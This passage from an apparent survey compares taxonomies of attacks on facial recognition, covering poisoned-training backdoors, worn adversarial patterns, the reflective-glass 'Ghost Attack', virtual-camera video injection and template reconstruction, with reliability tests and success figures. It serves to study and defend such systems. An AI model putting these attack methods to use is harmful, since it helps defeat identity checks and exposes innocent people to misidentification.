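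If the operator adds recognised queries to the reference database, an attacker's query can later become a reference. The attack belongs under the reference database if the attacker needs the stored copy, and under query matching if one wrong answer is enough. The fraudster in *Biometric Backdoors* needs the stored copy to return without a disguise. That attack worked within ten attempts in over 70% of cases when the attacker knew the extractor, and in around 15% when the attacker didn't. Wenger and colleagues note that an altered query could also corrupt a reference as a side effect, but that existing tools don't account for this.

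Backdoors are easy to confuse with worn patterns, because the trigger may be something the attacker wears. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used seven ordinary objects as triggers, including sunglasses, a bandana and earrings. They photographed ten volunteers wearing each object and added these photos to the training set under a wrong name. With a quarter of the training images poisoned, six of the seven triggers worked at least 98% of the time on one network. Earrings worked only 69% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the network being less sensitive to the edge of the face.

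An object is an adversarial pattern rather than a trigger if it would also fool a clean copy of the model. Sharif and colleagues' printed eyeglass frames fooled networks that nobody had tampered with, so that attack belongs under stage 5. The ordinary sunglasses work only because of the poisoned training images, so that attack belongs under stage 3, even though the wearer activates it at the camera.

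An attacker can also plant a backdoor in another component. *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 attack scenarios on 20 combinations of detector, liveness check and extractor, and concludes that one backdoored model is enough to compromise a complete system. In one type of attack, the trigger makes the detector report landmarks rotated by 30 degrees, so the software misaligns the face. An insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and an accomplice later passes as the insider by wearing it too. The false match appears in query matching, but the faulty component is the detector, so the target is preprocessing. The point of entry has no stage number, because the framework's training stage covers only the feature extractor.

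### The Ghost Attack

*Ghost Attack*, by Fitzsimmons and Czajka, describes a single action aimed at three components. A sheet of glass between the attacker, P, and the camera reflects a picture of another person, Q, into the lens. The camera records a blend of the two,

$$x'=(1-R)\,x_P+R\,x_Q,$$

where $R$ is the share of light that the glass reflects. Theatres used this illusion, known as Pepper's ghost, in the 19th century. The attacker needs no access to the recognition model and doesn't compute a pattern.

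The attacker looks for a balance of brightness at which the blend matches Q but still passes two fraud checks, presentation attack detection and morph detection. Morph detection flags pictures that combine two people.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not test live people. They displayed photos of 100 people on a laptop screen in place of attackers and filmed them with reflections of varying strength. They then ran 8,482 frames through five face matchers. With the threshold set for a false match rate of 5%, the frames matched these people:

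| Matcher | P, the attacker | Q, the reflected person | A third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 37.3% | 0.47% | 0.08% |
| AdaFace | 59.5% | 8.35% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 61.9% | 9.30% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 55.6% | 6.07% | 20.35% |
| ArcFace | 57.0% | 6.73% | 25.34% |

The researchers' highest impersonation rate was 32.75%, for ArcFace, but most of those frames matched a person who appeared in neither picture. At a false match rate of 1%, ArcFace matched no frames to Q, yet 81% of the videos still contained at least one false match. The intended impersonation worked best against buffalo_l, which matched 7.26% of frames to Q at the same rate. Both thresholds are much looser than the one-in-a-million false match rate NIST used for border photos, so a real operator would probably see fewer false matches. The researchers also report that 35% to 45% of frames evaded recognition, but their definition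 of evasion is unclear.

They tested the fraud checks separately. For each detector, the baseline is the share of images it accepted without the reflection, or the share of ordinary digital morphs it missed:

| Detector | Looks for | Baseline | Reflected faces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Presentation attacks | 94.25% of plain screen photos | 96.27% |
| DeepPixBiS | Presentation attacks | 89.75% of plain screen photos | 79.80% |
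| DeepFace | Presentation attacks | 95.00% of plain screen photos | 87.60% |
| ResNet-50 | Morphs | 40% of digital morphs | 15.96% |
| ConvNeXT | Morphs | 0% of digital morphs | 20.44% |
| EfficientNet | Morphs | 0% of digital morphs | 50.50% |
| ViT-B/16 | Morphs | 100% of digital morphs | 61.20% |

The baselines for presentation attacks undermine that part of the result. A photo on a laptop screen is itself a presentation attack, and the detectors accepted 90% to 95% of these photos without a reflection. Adding the reflection made two of the three detectors more likely to classify the photos as attacks. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that testing live people would not change their main conclusions, but their data are not evidence that a reflection can get past a working detector.

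The morph detectors ConvNeXT and EfficientNet caught every digital morph but missed many of the reflections, so a detector trained on digital morphs may not recognise optical ones. ViT-B/16 missed all the digital morphs too, so its result is much weaker evidence of this.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka say that the attack breaks all three components simultaneously, but they give no figure for frames that got past all three. If the outcomes were independent, a system using buffalo_l, DeepPixBiS and EfficientNet would accept about 3.7% of frames as Q, since $0.093\times0.798\times0.505\approx0.037$. The outcomes probably aren't independent, because a stronger reflection should make a match to Q more likely but may also be easier to detect.

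When one action targets several components, the attack should be classified by the stage of the component that the attacker ultimately needs to fool. The Ghost Attack therefore belongs under query matching, because deceiving both fraud checks doesn't help the attacker if the matcher still returns P, and an operator without fraud checks can be beaten by deceiving the matcher alone. The record should list the two fraud checks as further targets and give the result for each component separately. If an attacker used the reflection while an official took an enrolment photo, the target would be the reference database.

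### Three coding rules compared

Much of the ambiguity comes from mixing three rules for coding attacks. Coding by point of entry shows the operator where to block the attacker's change. Coding by the component that fails, or would fail if the attack worked, shows what to repair or replace. Coding by where the effect appears shows where to look for signs of an attack.

| Attack | Point of entry | Component that fails | Where the effect appears |
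|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pattern against a detector | Image collection | Face detector (2a) | Preprocessing |
| Worn pattern against an extractor | Image collection | Query matching (5) | Query matching |
| Anonymised photo | Image collection | None (2b by convention) | Query matching |
| Altered photo used as a reference | Image collection | Reference database (4) | Query matching, with a later photo |
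| Disguised query that the system stores | Image collection | Reference database (4) | Query matching, on a later visit |
| Backdoored extractor | Training (3) | Feature extractor (3) | Query matching, with the trigger |
| Backdoored detector | Training of the detector (no stage) | Face detector (2) | Query matching, with the trigger |
| Ghost Attack | Image collection | Query matching (5) and two fraud checks | Query matching |

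Six of these eight attacks enter at image collection and seven take effect in query matching, so neither the entry point nor the point of effect separates them well. The component that fails does separate them well, so it is the best choice for the stage number. The entry point and the point of effect still deserve their own fields. For example, a defense at the camera can stop a disguised face from entering, but it can't repair a database that already contains one.

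An attack that takes several steps also needs a line for each step. A new step begins whenever the attacker or an accomplice has to act again later. The Ghost Attack has one step. An attack through a backdoored extractor has at least two, because someone has to poison the training images and later wear the trigger. The attack that relies on an insider has three, because the insider also has to enrol. All the steps of an attack should share one attack number so that nobody counts them as separate attacks.

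*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rules to classify 284 attacks on AI agents, which are language-model systems that can use tools and take actions. It records where malicious content enters separately from what activates it, and assigns each attack one main class based on its decisive mechanism. It doesn't split an attack merely because the attack passes through several phases or does several kinds of harm.

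### Testing the rules with two coders

To find out whether the rules are repeatable, two people can classify the same attacks separately and compare their answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that they classify 20 attacks by stage and agree on 15. They would agree on some of them by luck. If each coder puts 8 attacks under query matching, 6 under preprocessing, 4 under the reference database and 2 under training, the agreement expected by chance is $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.30$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

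$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.75-0.30}{1-0.30}\approx0.64,$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the Landis and Koch scale, which *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) uses to judge agreement between AI models, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

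Twenty attacks are too few for a firm conclusion. The approximate 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from 0.37 to 0.91, or from "fair" to "almost perfect" on the same scale. With 100 attacks and the same rates of agreement, it would run from about 0.52 to 0.76.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement if a category is rare. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators classified 300 records of responses to AI incidents. They agreed on about 97% of the records on whether courts or law enforcement had intervened, with a kappa of 0.91. They agreed equally often about protections against conflicts of interest, but kappa was only 0.17 because between them they applied that label to just ten records. Few published attacks target the training of the extractor, so a test of the stages should report the raw counts as well as kappa.

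Nobody seems to have published such a test of Wenger and colleagues' framework, but tests of other attack taxonomies suggest what to expect. Two coders working with Truong-Le and colleagues chose the same main class for 79% of 159 attacks, a kappa of 0.75. Each had first picked out attacks from the sources independently, and only 164 of the 367 attacks they identified appeared on both lists. Because they agreed much better on how to label an attack than on what counted as one, a test for facial recognition should also compare how the coders divide each paper into attacks.

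Studies of how well people apply ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques from the nonprofit MITRE, report very different results. *How Hard Is It to Speak ATT&CK?* (Savchenko, 2025) reports preliminary studies in which 44 computer science students recognised about 80% of the attackers' procedures but misclassified about two thirds when assigning them to techniques. By contrast, *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports kappas above 0.70 for annotators who had training and written guidance on common disagreements. The tasks and measures differ, but the results are consistent with written rules and practice helping.

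The Jaccard index is more suitable for fields that can hold several answers, such as the three components in the Ghost Attack. It divides the number of entries that both coders gave by the number that at least one of them gave. If one coder lists the matcher and the liveness check, and the other lists those two and the morph detector, the index is 2/3, or about 0.67. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports an average of 0.71 for three coders in a pilot of an AI security incident taxonomy, though on only five incidents.

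The coders should discuss their disagreements only after calculating the scores. If they then change a rule, they should test it on new attacks, because they will remember what they decided about the old ones.

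## How other classifications divide the same attacks

Other schemes group the same attacks differently because their designers had different questions in mind. A bank's security officer wants to know where an intruder could get in, while a machine learning researcher wants to know whether the attacker tampered with the training data.

### Points of attack inside a biometric system

*An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001) looks for security holes in unsupervised systems that check identity remotely, as in online shopping. It studies fingerprints, but its system layout also applies to facial recognition. It marks eight points of attack, which *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Biometric Systems* (Abdullayeva, Imamverdiyev and colleagues, 2008) describes one by one. "Template" is the biometric term for a stored reference, such as an embedding.

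1. Sensor: the attacker presents a fake, such as a face mask.
2. Connection from sensor to feature extractor: the attacker replays a stored recording.
3. Feature extractor: a malicious program produces features that the attacker has chosen.
4. Connection from extractor to matcher: the attacker replaces the extracted features.
5. Matcher: the attacker replaces the similarity scores.
6. Template database: the attacker alters a stored template.
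7. Connection from database to matcher: the attacker changes a template on its way to the comparison.
8. Final decision: the attacker inserts or blocks the answer.

Half of these points are connections, which are not separate stages in Wenger and colleagues' five-stage scheme, but the list has no point for training. To corrupt the extractor, an attacker had to get a malicious program into it, because extractors of that period did not usually learn from photos posted by strangers.

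Bartlow and Cukic extended this work in 2005 to 20 attack points and 22 vulnerabilities. They added the administrators who supervise the system, the surrounding computer network, and any token the user presents, such as a smart card, so their classification also covers attacks by insiders and ordinary hacking. Abdullayeva and colleagues then merged several such schemes into a list of 23 vulnerabilities, which mixes methods (replaying a recording), causes (power cuts) and natural accidents (an impostor who happens to look like the victim).

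In *Biometric System Security*, Adler (2007) follows data through ten modules. One module, segmentation, separates the face from the background. Adler's example is a surveillance system whose detector requires two visible eyes, so a person can avoid detection by covering one. A patch that hides a face from the detector also attacks segmentation, so this module is the closest match to subtype 2a in any of the older schemes.

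Adler also credits Cukic and Bartlow with applying attack trees to biometrics. An attack tree breaks a goal into alternatives, any one of which is enough, and sets of steps that are all necessary. The cheapest alternative determines the cost of the attack. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, says a custom silicone mask costs over $3,000. Suppose a mask costs exactly $3,000, and the only other way to pass as P is to break into the database for $4,000 and learn the template format for another $3,000. An attacker who cares only about cost would buy the mask. If a liveness check raised the cost of a convincing mask to $9,000, the attacker would switch to the database, so the check would raise the cost of the attack to only $7,000.

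### Agents, vectors and vulnerabilities

In *Biometric Attack Vectors and Defences*, Roberts (2006) objects that the models had become so complex that they were less useful to practitioners. A single diagram had to show who attacks, where they attack and what weakness they exploit. Roberts separates these into threat agents, threat vectors and system vulnerabilities, so that an organisation can assess the risk of each and then combine the results.

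The vectors alone have 17 headings, close to Bartlow and Cukic's 20 points. The scheme is easier to use mainly because it doesn't mix people with places. It also fits some recent attacks well. Roberts's examples of denial of service include radio-frequency interference and strobe lights aimed at optical sensors. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used radio-frequency interference against a phone camera 20 years later.

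The threat agents are impostors, attackers and authorised users. The last category covers people who compromise the system by mistake, so a bribed administrator can only be classed as an attacker. This is an odd gap, because Roberts stresses the danger from insiders. A 2005 New Zealand survey of computer crime in general, not biometrics, found that 60% of organisations with computer security incidents had experienced some from outside and 70% some from inside.

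Joshi, Mazumdar and Dey (2018), in *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System*, discuss insiders in more detail. An administrator might change the system's settings, enrol an outsider under a false identity, misuse an emergency procedure, or collect more biometric data than the system needs and sell it. They suggest dividing enrolment between departments so that no single official can complete a fraudulent enrolment. Their diagram has 16 attack points, although their introduction gives the number as 15.

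### Standards for attacks at the camera and behind it

A laboratory that tests spoofing detectors needs a narrow definition of what to test. ISO/IEC 30107-1, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers only what a person presents to a properly working sensor. It excludes tampering with the sensor, attacks on connections, and morphed photos submitted at enrolment.

The standard divides these attackers into impostors, who want the system to recognise them as someone else, and concealers, who don't want it to recognise them. Busch's examples of concealment include posing at an unusual angle and evading face detection, so the concealer category covers attacks at different stages of the pipeline.

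The definition of a concealer also varies. In 30107-1, a concealer wants to avoid recognition as anyone known to the system, while in the vocabulary standard that Busch quotes, a concealer wants to avoid a match to their own reference. In the two-dimensional example, P's altered query at 75 degrees matches Q, so it succeeds under the vocabulary standard but fails under 30107-1. The difference matters on a watchlist, because guards may stop P whether the query matches P or Q.

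Both definitions depend on intention, which no detector can measure. Busch notes that make-up attacks are hard to detect because honest users wear make-up too.

For testing, the ISO/IEC 30107 series further divides attacks by "species", meaning objects made by the same method, and laboratories report the error rate for each species separately. An overall rate could hide a detector's failure on one species. For example, a detector that misses 1% of 900 printed photos and 80% of 100 masks misses only 8.9% of the attacks overall.

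A separate project, ISO/IEC 25456, covers injection attacks. The first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), builds on a European specification, CEN/TS 18099:2024. It defines an injection attack as replacing the captured sample before feature extraction, which corresponds to the second of Ratha and colleagues' points. A detector that looks for screen glare might catch a face-swapped video played in front of the camera, but it would find no glare if the attacker fed in the same video through a virtual webcam.

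The draft classifies each injection attack by its method, which is how the data get in, and its instrument, which is what the data show. An operator can therefore defend against the method, for example by checking that the camera is real, or against the instrument, by looking for signs of a deepfake. The draft covers enrolment as well as recognition, so an injection attack could belong under either the reference database or query matching.

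### Attacks on systems that learn from data

In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on systems that learn from data, such as spam filters, along three axes. The first is whether the attack changes the training data (causative) or exploits or probes the trained system without changing it (exploratory). The second is whether it gets something harmful past the system (integrity) or causes so many errors that the system becomes useless (availability). The third is whether it is targeted at particular cases or indiscriminate.

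The axes work well for backdoors, which are causative, targeted attacks on integrity, but are harder to apply to reference photos. If the operator trains a classifier on P's photos, as Shan and colleagues assumed when they designed Fawkes, a cloaked photo is clearly training data. If the operator only stores the photo's embedding, no model is trained on it, yet the later error is much the same.

The meaning of "integrity" also depends on the task. At a bank's login screen, impersonation violates integrity because a false match lets a fraudster in. On a watchlist, dodging violates it because a false non-match lets a wanted person through.

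*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a common language for the whole field. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, which include facial recognition, its index groups attacks under availability, integrity, privacy and the supply chain. The index also separates clean-label poisoning, in which the altered images keep their correct labels, from other poisoning. Unlearnable photos of P, still labelled as P, are a form of clean-label poisoning.

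The categories are meant to overlap. Model poisoning appears under availability, integrity and the supply chain, with a different code each time. NIST reported in June 2025 that Vassilev and colleagues' report contains an error on the page where the index begins, so anyone who copies the codes should look for a corrected edition.

### Steps in a real intrusion

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on ATT&CK, is organised to help security teams investigating a break-in reconstruct what the intruder did, from first preparations to final damage. Its 2026.07 version has 16 tactics, each a goal the intruder pursues at a given step, such as reconnaissance, initial access or persistence.

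ATLAS documents a fraud against face verification in a Shanghai tax system. According to AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, two people began the scheme in 2018, set up a shell company, sent invoices to supposed clients and collected $77 million. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record, divides the fraud into eight steps. In the last three, the fraudsters presented a generated video through a virtual camera (AI model access), got past the face check (initial access) and issued the invoices (impact).

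AVID labels the same fraud an "adversarial example". That label is doubtful if the term has its usual meaning of an input optimised to make a model err. A video that closely resembles the victim should match the victim, so the fraud can succeed even when the matcher works correctly. In ISO/IEC's terms, the fraud was an injection attack. Under the five stages, it belongs to query matching, with any liveness check as a further target.

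Wenger and colleagues' table of tools contains no confirmed physical attack on a commercial face recognition service, but MITRE's own red team, a group that attacks systems to test them, demonstrated one in a ten-step exercise. According to the ATLAS record in PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, the team combined ordinary intrusion techniques, such as finding valid accounts, with an attack in front of the camera. A classification that assigns each attack to one stage would record the attack at the camera and could easily omit the stolen account.

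ATLAS also includes demonstrations that caused no loss. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a case from the biometrics company iProov, whose red team used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass remote identity checks in a test environment. Counts of ATLAS cases should therefore separate exercises from crimes.

### Where the image changes and what kind of fake it is

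Wei and colleagues divide methods of hiding identity into physical, sensor and digital domains, and see the choice between them as mainly about trust. A physical disguise prevents an identifiable image from existing, and privacy features in a sensor prevent one from leaving the camera. Digital methods start from an identifiable image, so the person has to trust whoever holds it until the software has removed their identity from it.

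This classification suits someone choosing a form of protection, but it fits impersonation poorly. Wei and colleagues require that a protected image match neither the person shown nor anyone else. Their survey presents Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames as a founding example of physical protection, but the frames fail this requirement when a wearer uses them to pass as another person.

Kilany and Mahfouz want defences that work even when the operator doesn't know which kind of attack to expect. They divide attacks on face verification into spoofing with physical objects, adversarial perturbations that people can't see, and digital manipulation with generative models. The first category is defined by the attack's material, the second by its visibility and the third by the tool used, so an attack can fit two categories or none. They list eyeglasses under spoofing, but their table of perturbation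 methods also includes a physical attack. A genuine recording of the victim, injected behind the camera, would fit no category because it involves no physical object, perturbation or generated face. Kilany and Mahfouz also define poisoning but don't assign it to a category.

### Eight attacks under every scheme

The table applies the schemes to the same eight attacks. The attacker wears the detector patch and the eyeglass frames, the injected video shows a generated face during a login, and an insider or intruder edits the template directly. Brackets mark a loose fit. For ATLAS, the table gives the tactic of the decisive step. Bartlow and Cukic's framework has no column because it extends the earlier points, and its three additions matter here mainly for an insider who edits a template.

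| Attack | Five stages | Ratha and colleagues | Roberts | ISO/IEC | Barreno and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | ATLAS | Wei and colleagues | Kilany and Mahfouz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping block | 1 | None | None | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Camera interference | 1 | (Point 1) | Denial of service | None | (Exploratory, availability) | None | Impact | Sensor | None |
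| Detector patch | 2a | Point 1 | (Fake physical biometric) | Concealer | Exploratory, integrity | Evasion | Attack staging | Physical | Spoofing |
| Unlearnable data | 3 | None | None | None | Causative, availability | Clean-label poisoning | Attack staging | (Digital) | None |
| Cloaked reference | 4 | (Point 6) | None | None | (Causative, integrity) | (Targeted poisoning) | Attack staging | Digital | (Perturbation) |
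| Eyeglass frames | 5 | Point 1 | Fake physical biometric | Impostor or concealer | Exploratory, integrity | Evasion | Attack staging | Physical | Spoofing |
| Injected video | 5 | Point 2 | False data injection | Injection attack | (Exploratory, integrity) | (Evasion) | Initial access | None | Digital manipulation |
| Altered template | 4 | Point 6 | Unauthorised template modification | None | None | None | Impact | None | None |

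Only the five-stage scheme has a place for the scraping block. The other schemes classify attempts to fool or break into a system, or alterations to an image, and stopping photos from being scraped from a website involves neither. However, the comparison favours the five stages because six of the eight attacks are of kinds that Wenger and colleagues set out to cover, whereas a list drawn from bank fraud would favour Roberts's scheme.

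The stages also group attacks that an operator would want to keep apart. The eyeglass frames and the injected video share stage 5, although a guard at the door could spot the frames but could do nothing about the video. Ratha and colleagues separate these two, as do the ISO/IEC documents. However, Ratha and colleagues put the patch and the frames at the same point, even though a better face detector would help against only one of them. That grouping is reasonable for someone buying a spoofing detector, which has to inspect both at the camera.

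The cloaked reference shows how much the schemes depend on the setting they were written for. Roberts's closest vector is false enrolment, in which an accurate face enters the database under a false name. A cloak instead puts an inaccurate face under the right name. Biometric schemes from the 2000s had little reason to include cloaking, since people enrolled in front of a sensor and operators did not build databases from scraped photos. Kilany and Mahfouz's definition of a perturbation doesn't quite cover cloaking either, because they describe noise added to query images.

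ATLAS classifies seven of the eight attacks but puts four of them under attack staging, the tactic for preparing an attack on a model. The tactic alone therefore doesn't distinguish a poisoned training photo from a pair of glasses. ATLAS makes such distinctions through the techniques listed under each tactic.

### What the five stages leave out

Wenger and colleagues' notation makes it easy to check for gaps. The system's answer is $C(f(G(x)),D)$, and the attacks they describe either deny the operator the photo $x$ or alter $x$, $f$ or $D$. None of them alters the classifier $C$. An overridden decision does exactly that:

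$$C'(f(G(x)),D)\neq C(f(G(x)),D).$$

Joshi and colleagues describe an administrator who lowers the match threshold to let an accomplice in. In the toy example, a query at 80 degrees has a similarity of 0.17 to P, so the system rejects it at a threshold of 0.5. If the administrator lowers the threshold to 0.1, the system accepts it as P, although the photo, the extractor and the reference are unchanged. Roberts describes a cruder version, in which the attacker sends a false acceptance directly to the door lock. Human reviewers are also part of the decision, and Adler points out that an attacker can provoke so many errors that the staff stop trusting the system.

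Insiders are a smaller problem for the classification, since the stage number still fits and the record can note their access separately.

Attacks on the connections between components are harder to classify. The point-of-entry field can show that a video entered the system after the camera, but no category fits well when a template is changed between the database and the matcher. The matcher receives a corrupted reference $D'$, as in a stage 4 attack, but the stored reference is correct, so replacing it with a clean photo, the usual remedy for a corrupted reference, would not help.

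Stealing a template changes no part of the formula, and the system still gives correct answers, so theft is not an attack by the definition used so far, though it can prepare for one. Adler explains that many older face templates were close to a linear transformation of the image, $y=Hx$, so a thief could reconstruct an approximate face as $\hat{x}=H^{\dagger}y$, where $H^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix $H$. A deep network is not linear, so this reconstruction doesn't carry over directly, but a thief with a copy of the extractor could search for an image whose embedding is close to the stolen one. Presenting that image to a camera would be an attack on query matching, and the theft would be an earlier step without a stage number.

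Most of these omissions follow from the framework's purpose. Wenger and colleagues wanted to compare what private individuals can do to avoid recognition, and private individuals can't change a threshold or tap a connection inside a police system. An operator who wants to protect a door would need Roberts's vectors, or something like them, as well as the stages.

The omission of stolen templates is the hardest to justify. It is consistent, because theft doesn't help P avoid recognition. But theft harms the same people the surveyed tools are meant to protect, and they can't replace their faces. Adler notes that one compromised sample can compromise every application that relies on the same feature.

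## Comparing attacks across stages: durability, coverage, cost and effect on others

The stage of an attack affects how long its protection lasts, whom it can protect, what it costs and who else may suffer. Wenger and colleagues compare the stages by five properties, taking for granted that an attack works in the first place:

- Long-term robustness: it keeps working as recognition systems improve.
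- Broad coverage: it works for people who already have unprotected photos online.
- No reliance on third parties: P can use it without help from a platform or other people.
- Low friction: it costs P little effort to use consistently.
- Low impact on others: it creates little risk for people who don't use it.

Each property is rated "achieved" if existing tools have it, "promising" if future tools could well have it, and "unknown" if achieving it would take significant progress and may not be possible.

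| Stage | Long-term robustness | Broad coverage | No third parties | Low friction | Low impact on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image collection | Promising | Unknown | Unknown | Promising | Achieved |
| 2. Preprocessing | Promising | Unknown | Achieved | Promising | Achieved |
| 3. Training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Promising | Unknown |
| 4. Reference database | Promising | Promising | Achieved | Promising | Unknown |
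| 5. Query matching | Unknown | Achieved | Achieved | Promising | Unknown |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements from 2021, not measurements, and some of them need changing.

### How long protection lasts

No tool in the survey, at any stage, gives strong protection against systems that keep improving. Long-term robustness is promising at Stages 1 and 2 because an operator who never gets a usable photo of P can't benefit from a better extractor. It is also promising at Stage 4 because P could in principle corrupt every reference, though existing tools don't reach all of P's photos. It is unknown at Stage 3 because the operator can switch extractors, and at Stage 5 because each altered query protects P only once and the operator may add it to the database.

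The rating for stage 4 should be lower, because an operator can retrain or replace its extractor after P has posted the cloaked photos. Wenger and colleagues warn elsewhere in the survey that an operator who keeps adapting may always win in the end.

Stage 2 needs two durability ratings. Hiding from a detector (2a) doesn't last, because a newer detector can find a face in a stored photo that an older one missed. But if anonymisation (2b) has really removed P's identity from a photo, no later extractor can recover it.

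### The argument from permanence

Wenger and colleagues also give a more general reason to doubt that altered photos can protect people for long:

1. A face changes slowly, so an old photo remains useful for years.
2. P can't recall a published photo once an operator has copied it.
3. The operator can try to break the protection as often as it likes and needs to succeed only once.
4. The protection therefore has to withstand everything any operator tries for as long as P's face remains recognisable.

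Many people have already taken this risk. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by 2021, according to Radiya-Dixit and colleagues.

The first premise is sound for adults. It is weaker for children, but even the 2024 Clearview algorithm that performed poorly on photos from people's early teens identified about four in five of those people ten years later.

The second premise has exceptions, since a court can order an operator to delete photos. But an operator may keep photos it is required to delete. In November 2026 British police inspectors found custody images still on file that should have been deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

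The third premise is plausible because one good reference can be enough. Wenger and colleagues cite a case in which Clearview identified someone from a single reference photo that showed the person's faint reflection in a mirror. However, the operator's success matters only if it comes while P still needs protection. Suppose a cloak works today and has a 10% chance each year of being defeated by an extractor. The probability that it still works would be 99% after a month but only 35% after ten years, so it could be adequate for a short trip but not for hiding from a stalker.

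The argument also applies to altered queries if the operator keeps the pictures. A shop system that deletes unmatched faces immediately can try to recognise P only once, but police who keep footage of a demonstration can search it again with every new matcher. The argument doesn't apply if nobody took a photo or if P's face was completely covered.

### Old photos

Wenger and colleagues rate only stage 5 attacks as having broad coverage, because an altered query can work no matter how many clean references the operator holds. They rate the coverage of attacks at stages 1 to 3 as unknown, because these disrupt the data used to build the system, and the operator may already have that data.

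That reason is incomplete for stages 1 and 2. New queries also pass through them, so a mask worn at a demonstration works regardless of what P posted ten years ago. The most important correction to the table is therefore to count both stages as achieving coverage when the attack affects queries, but not when it affects references.

They consider Stage 4 promising, partly because new cloaked photos could gradually disguise P's features in the database. Whether this works depends on how the system uses its references. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the operator averages one clean photo at 0 degrees with cloaked photos at −75 degrees. Three cloaked photos move the average to −58 degrees, so a clean query still matches. Four move it to −62 degrees, and the query no longer matches. Someone with 20 clean photos online would need 67 cloaked ones. If the system searches for the closest reference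 instead, no number of cloaked photos is enough, and Stage 4's rating should be lower.

### Help from others and effort

Wenger and colleagues rate stages 2, 4 and 5 as independent of third parties because P can alter the images alone. They rate stage 1 as unknown because only a platform can block scrapers, but P can cover their face without a platform's help. The stage 4 rating holds only for P's own photos. The case for that stage's coverage relies partly on volunteers' decoys, so the same tool may not deserve both the coverage and independence ratings.

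Stage 3 is rated unknown because one person contributes too few photos to spoil an extractor. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) does not justify changing that rating. It cut a network's accuracy on the protected people to 8%, half the figure that Huang and colleagues had reached, by altering only those people's photos. But it used the same kind of test as Huang and colleagues, so it is equally weak evidence that the protected people would escape recognition.

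Needing a third party can also have advantages. Wenger and colleagues expect platforms to protect people better than individuals can, because platforms also control the photos that friends post. But P has to trust the platform with the originals.

Every stage has the same friction rating because every existing tool disrupts P's life in some way, so readers can't use this column to choose between stages. The friction ratings also depend more on judgement than the other ratings do, since Wenger and colleagues knew of only one study in which researchers had asked people about such trade-offs in facial recognition.

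P has to cloak a photo only once but has to wear a pattern near every camera. If a pattern worked 95% of the time, independently at each camera, P would have only an 8% chance of passing 50 cameras unrecognised.

Newer tools require less preparation. FaceCloak needs only one photo. In nearly every comparison, it outperformed 11 other methods that also compute one pattern per person, although Yahn and colleagues took those methods' results from the original papers. The face paint that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested requires no photo or computation from the user, but few people would wear it to work.

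### Who bears a misidentification

Wenger and colleagues rate attacks on stages 1 and 2 as harmless to others because the operator gets no usable face of P. This rating is too generous for attacks that use a shirt printed with a real person's face or an anonymised face that happens to resemble somebody. They rate the effect of attacks on stages 3 to 5 as unknown because these attacks may make the system return another person's name.

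The risk to other people depends on how the operator uses the system. With a strict threshold, the system returns no match for many successful dodges. But if an altered photo keeps P off an investigator's list of candidates, everyone on that list is the wrong person.

Recent wrongful arrests show how serious a false match can be, though the reports don't attribute any of them to an attack. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against a detective proceed and ruled that an uncorroborated conclusion by AI can't justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six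 months in jail. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

If P had committed a crime and an altered photo led police to someone else, the mistake would harm both that person and P's victims. The police would be at fault for not checking the match, but P would have created the risk. P can reduce this risk by covering their face, or at least by avoiding tools such as Fawkes that steer the embedding towards a real person.

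### Unequal protection

The person the system names instead of P will often share P's race or sex. *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems* (Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues, 2021) found that extractors place faces from the same demographic group close together, and that faces altered with LowKey often stay in their original group.

The researchers also tested whether protection works equally well for everyone, using Face-Off, a tool that moves a photo's embedding towards a chosen person's, on 300 faces and 28,700 pairs of people. White faces reached their targets most often, both on the network used to compute the changes and on others. The paper contradicts itself on whether minority faces need larger or smaller changes, so the success rates are better evidence. Both accounts might be true if minority faces need smaller changes to fool a known network, because smaller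 changes tend to transfer less well to an unknown one.

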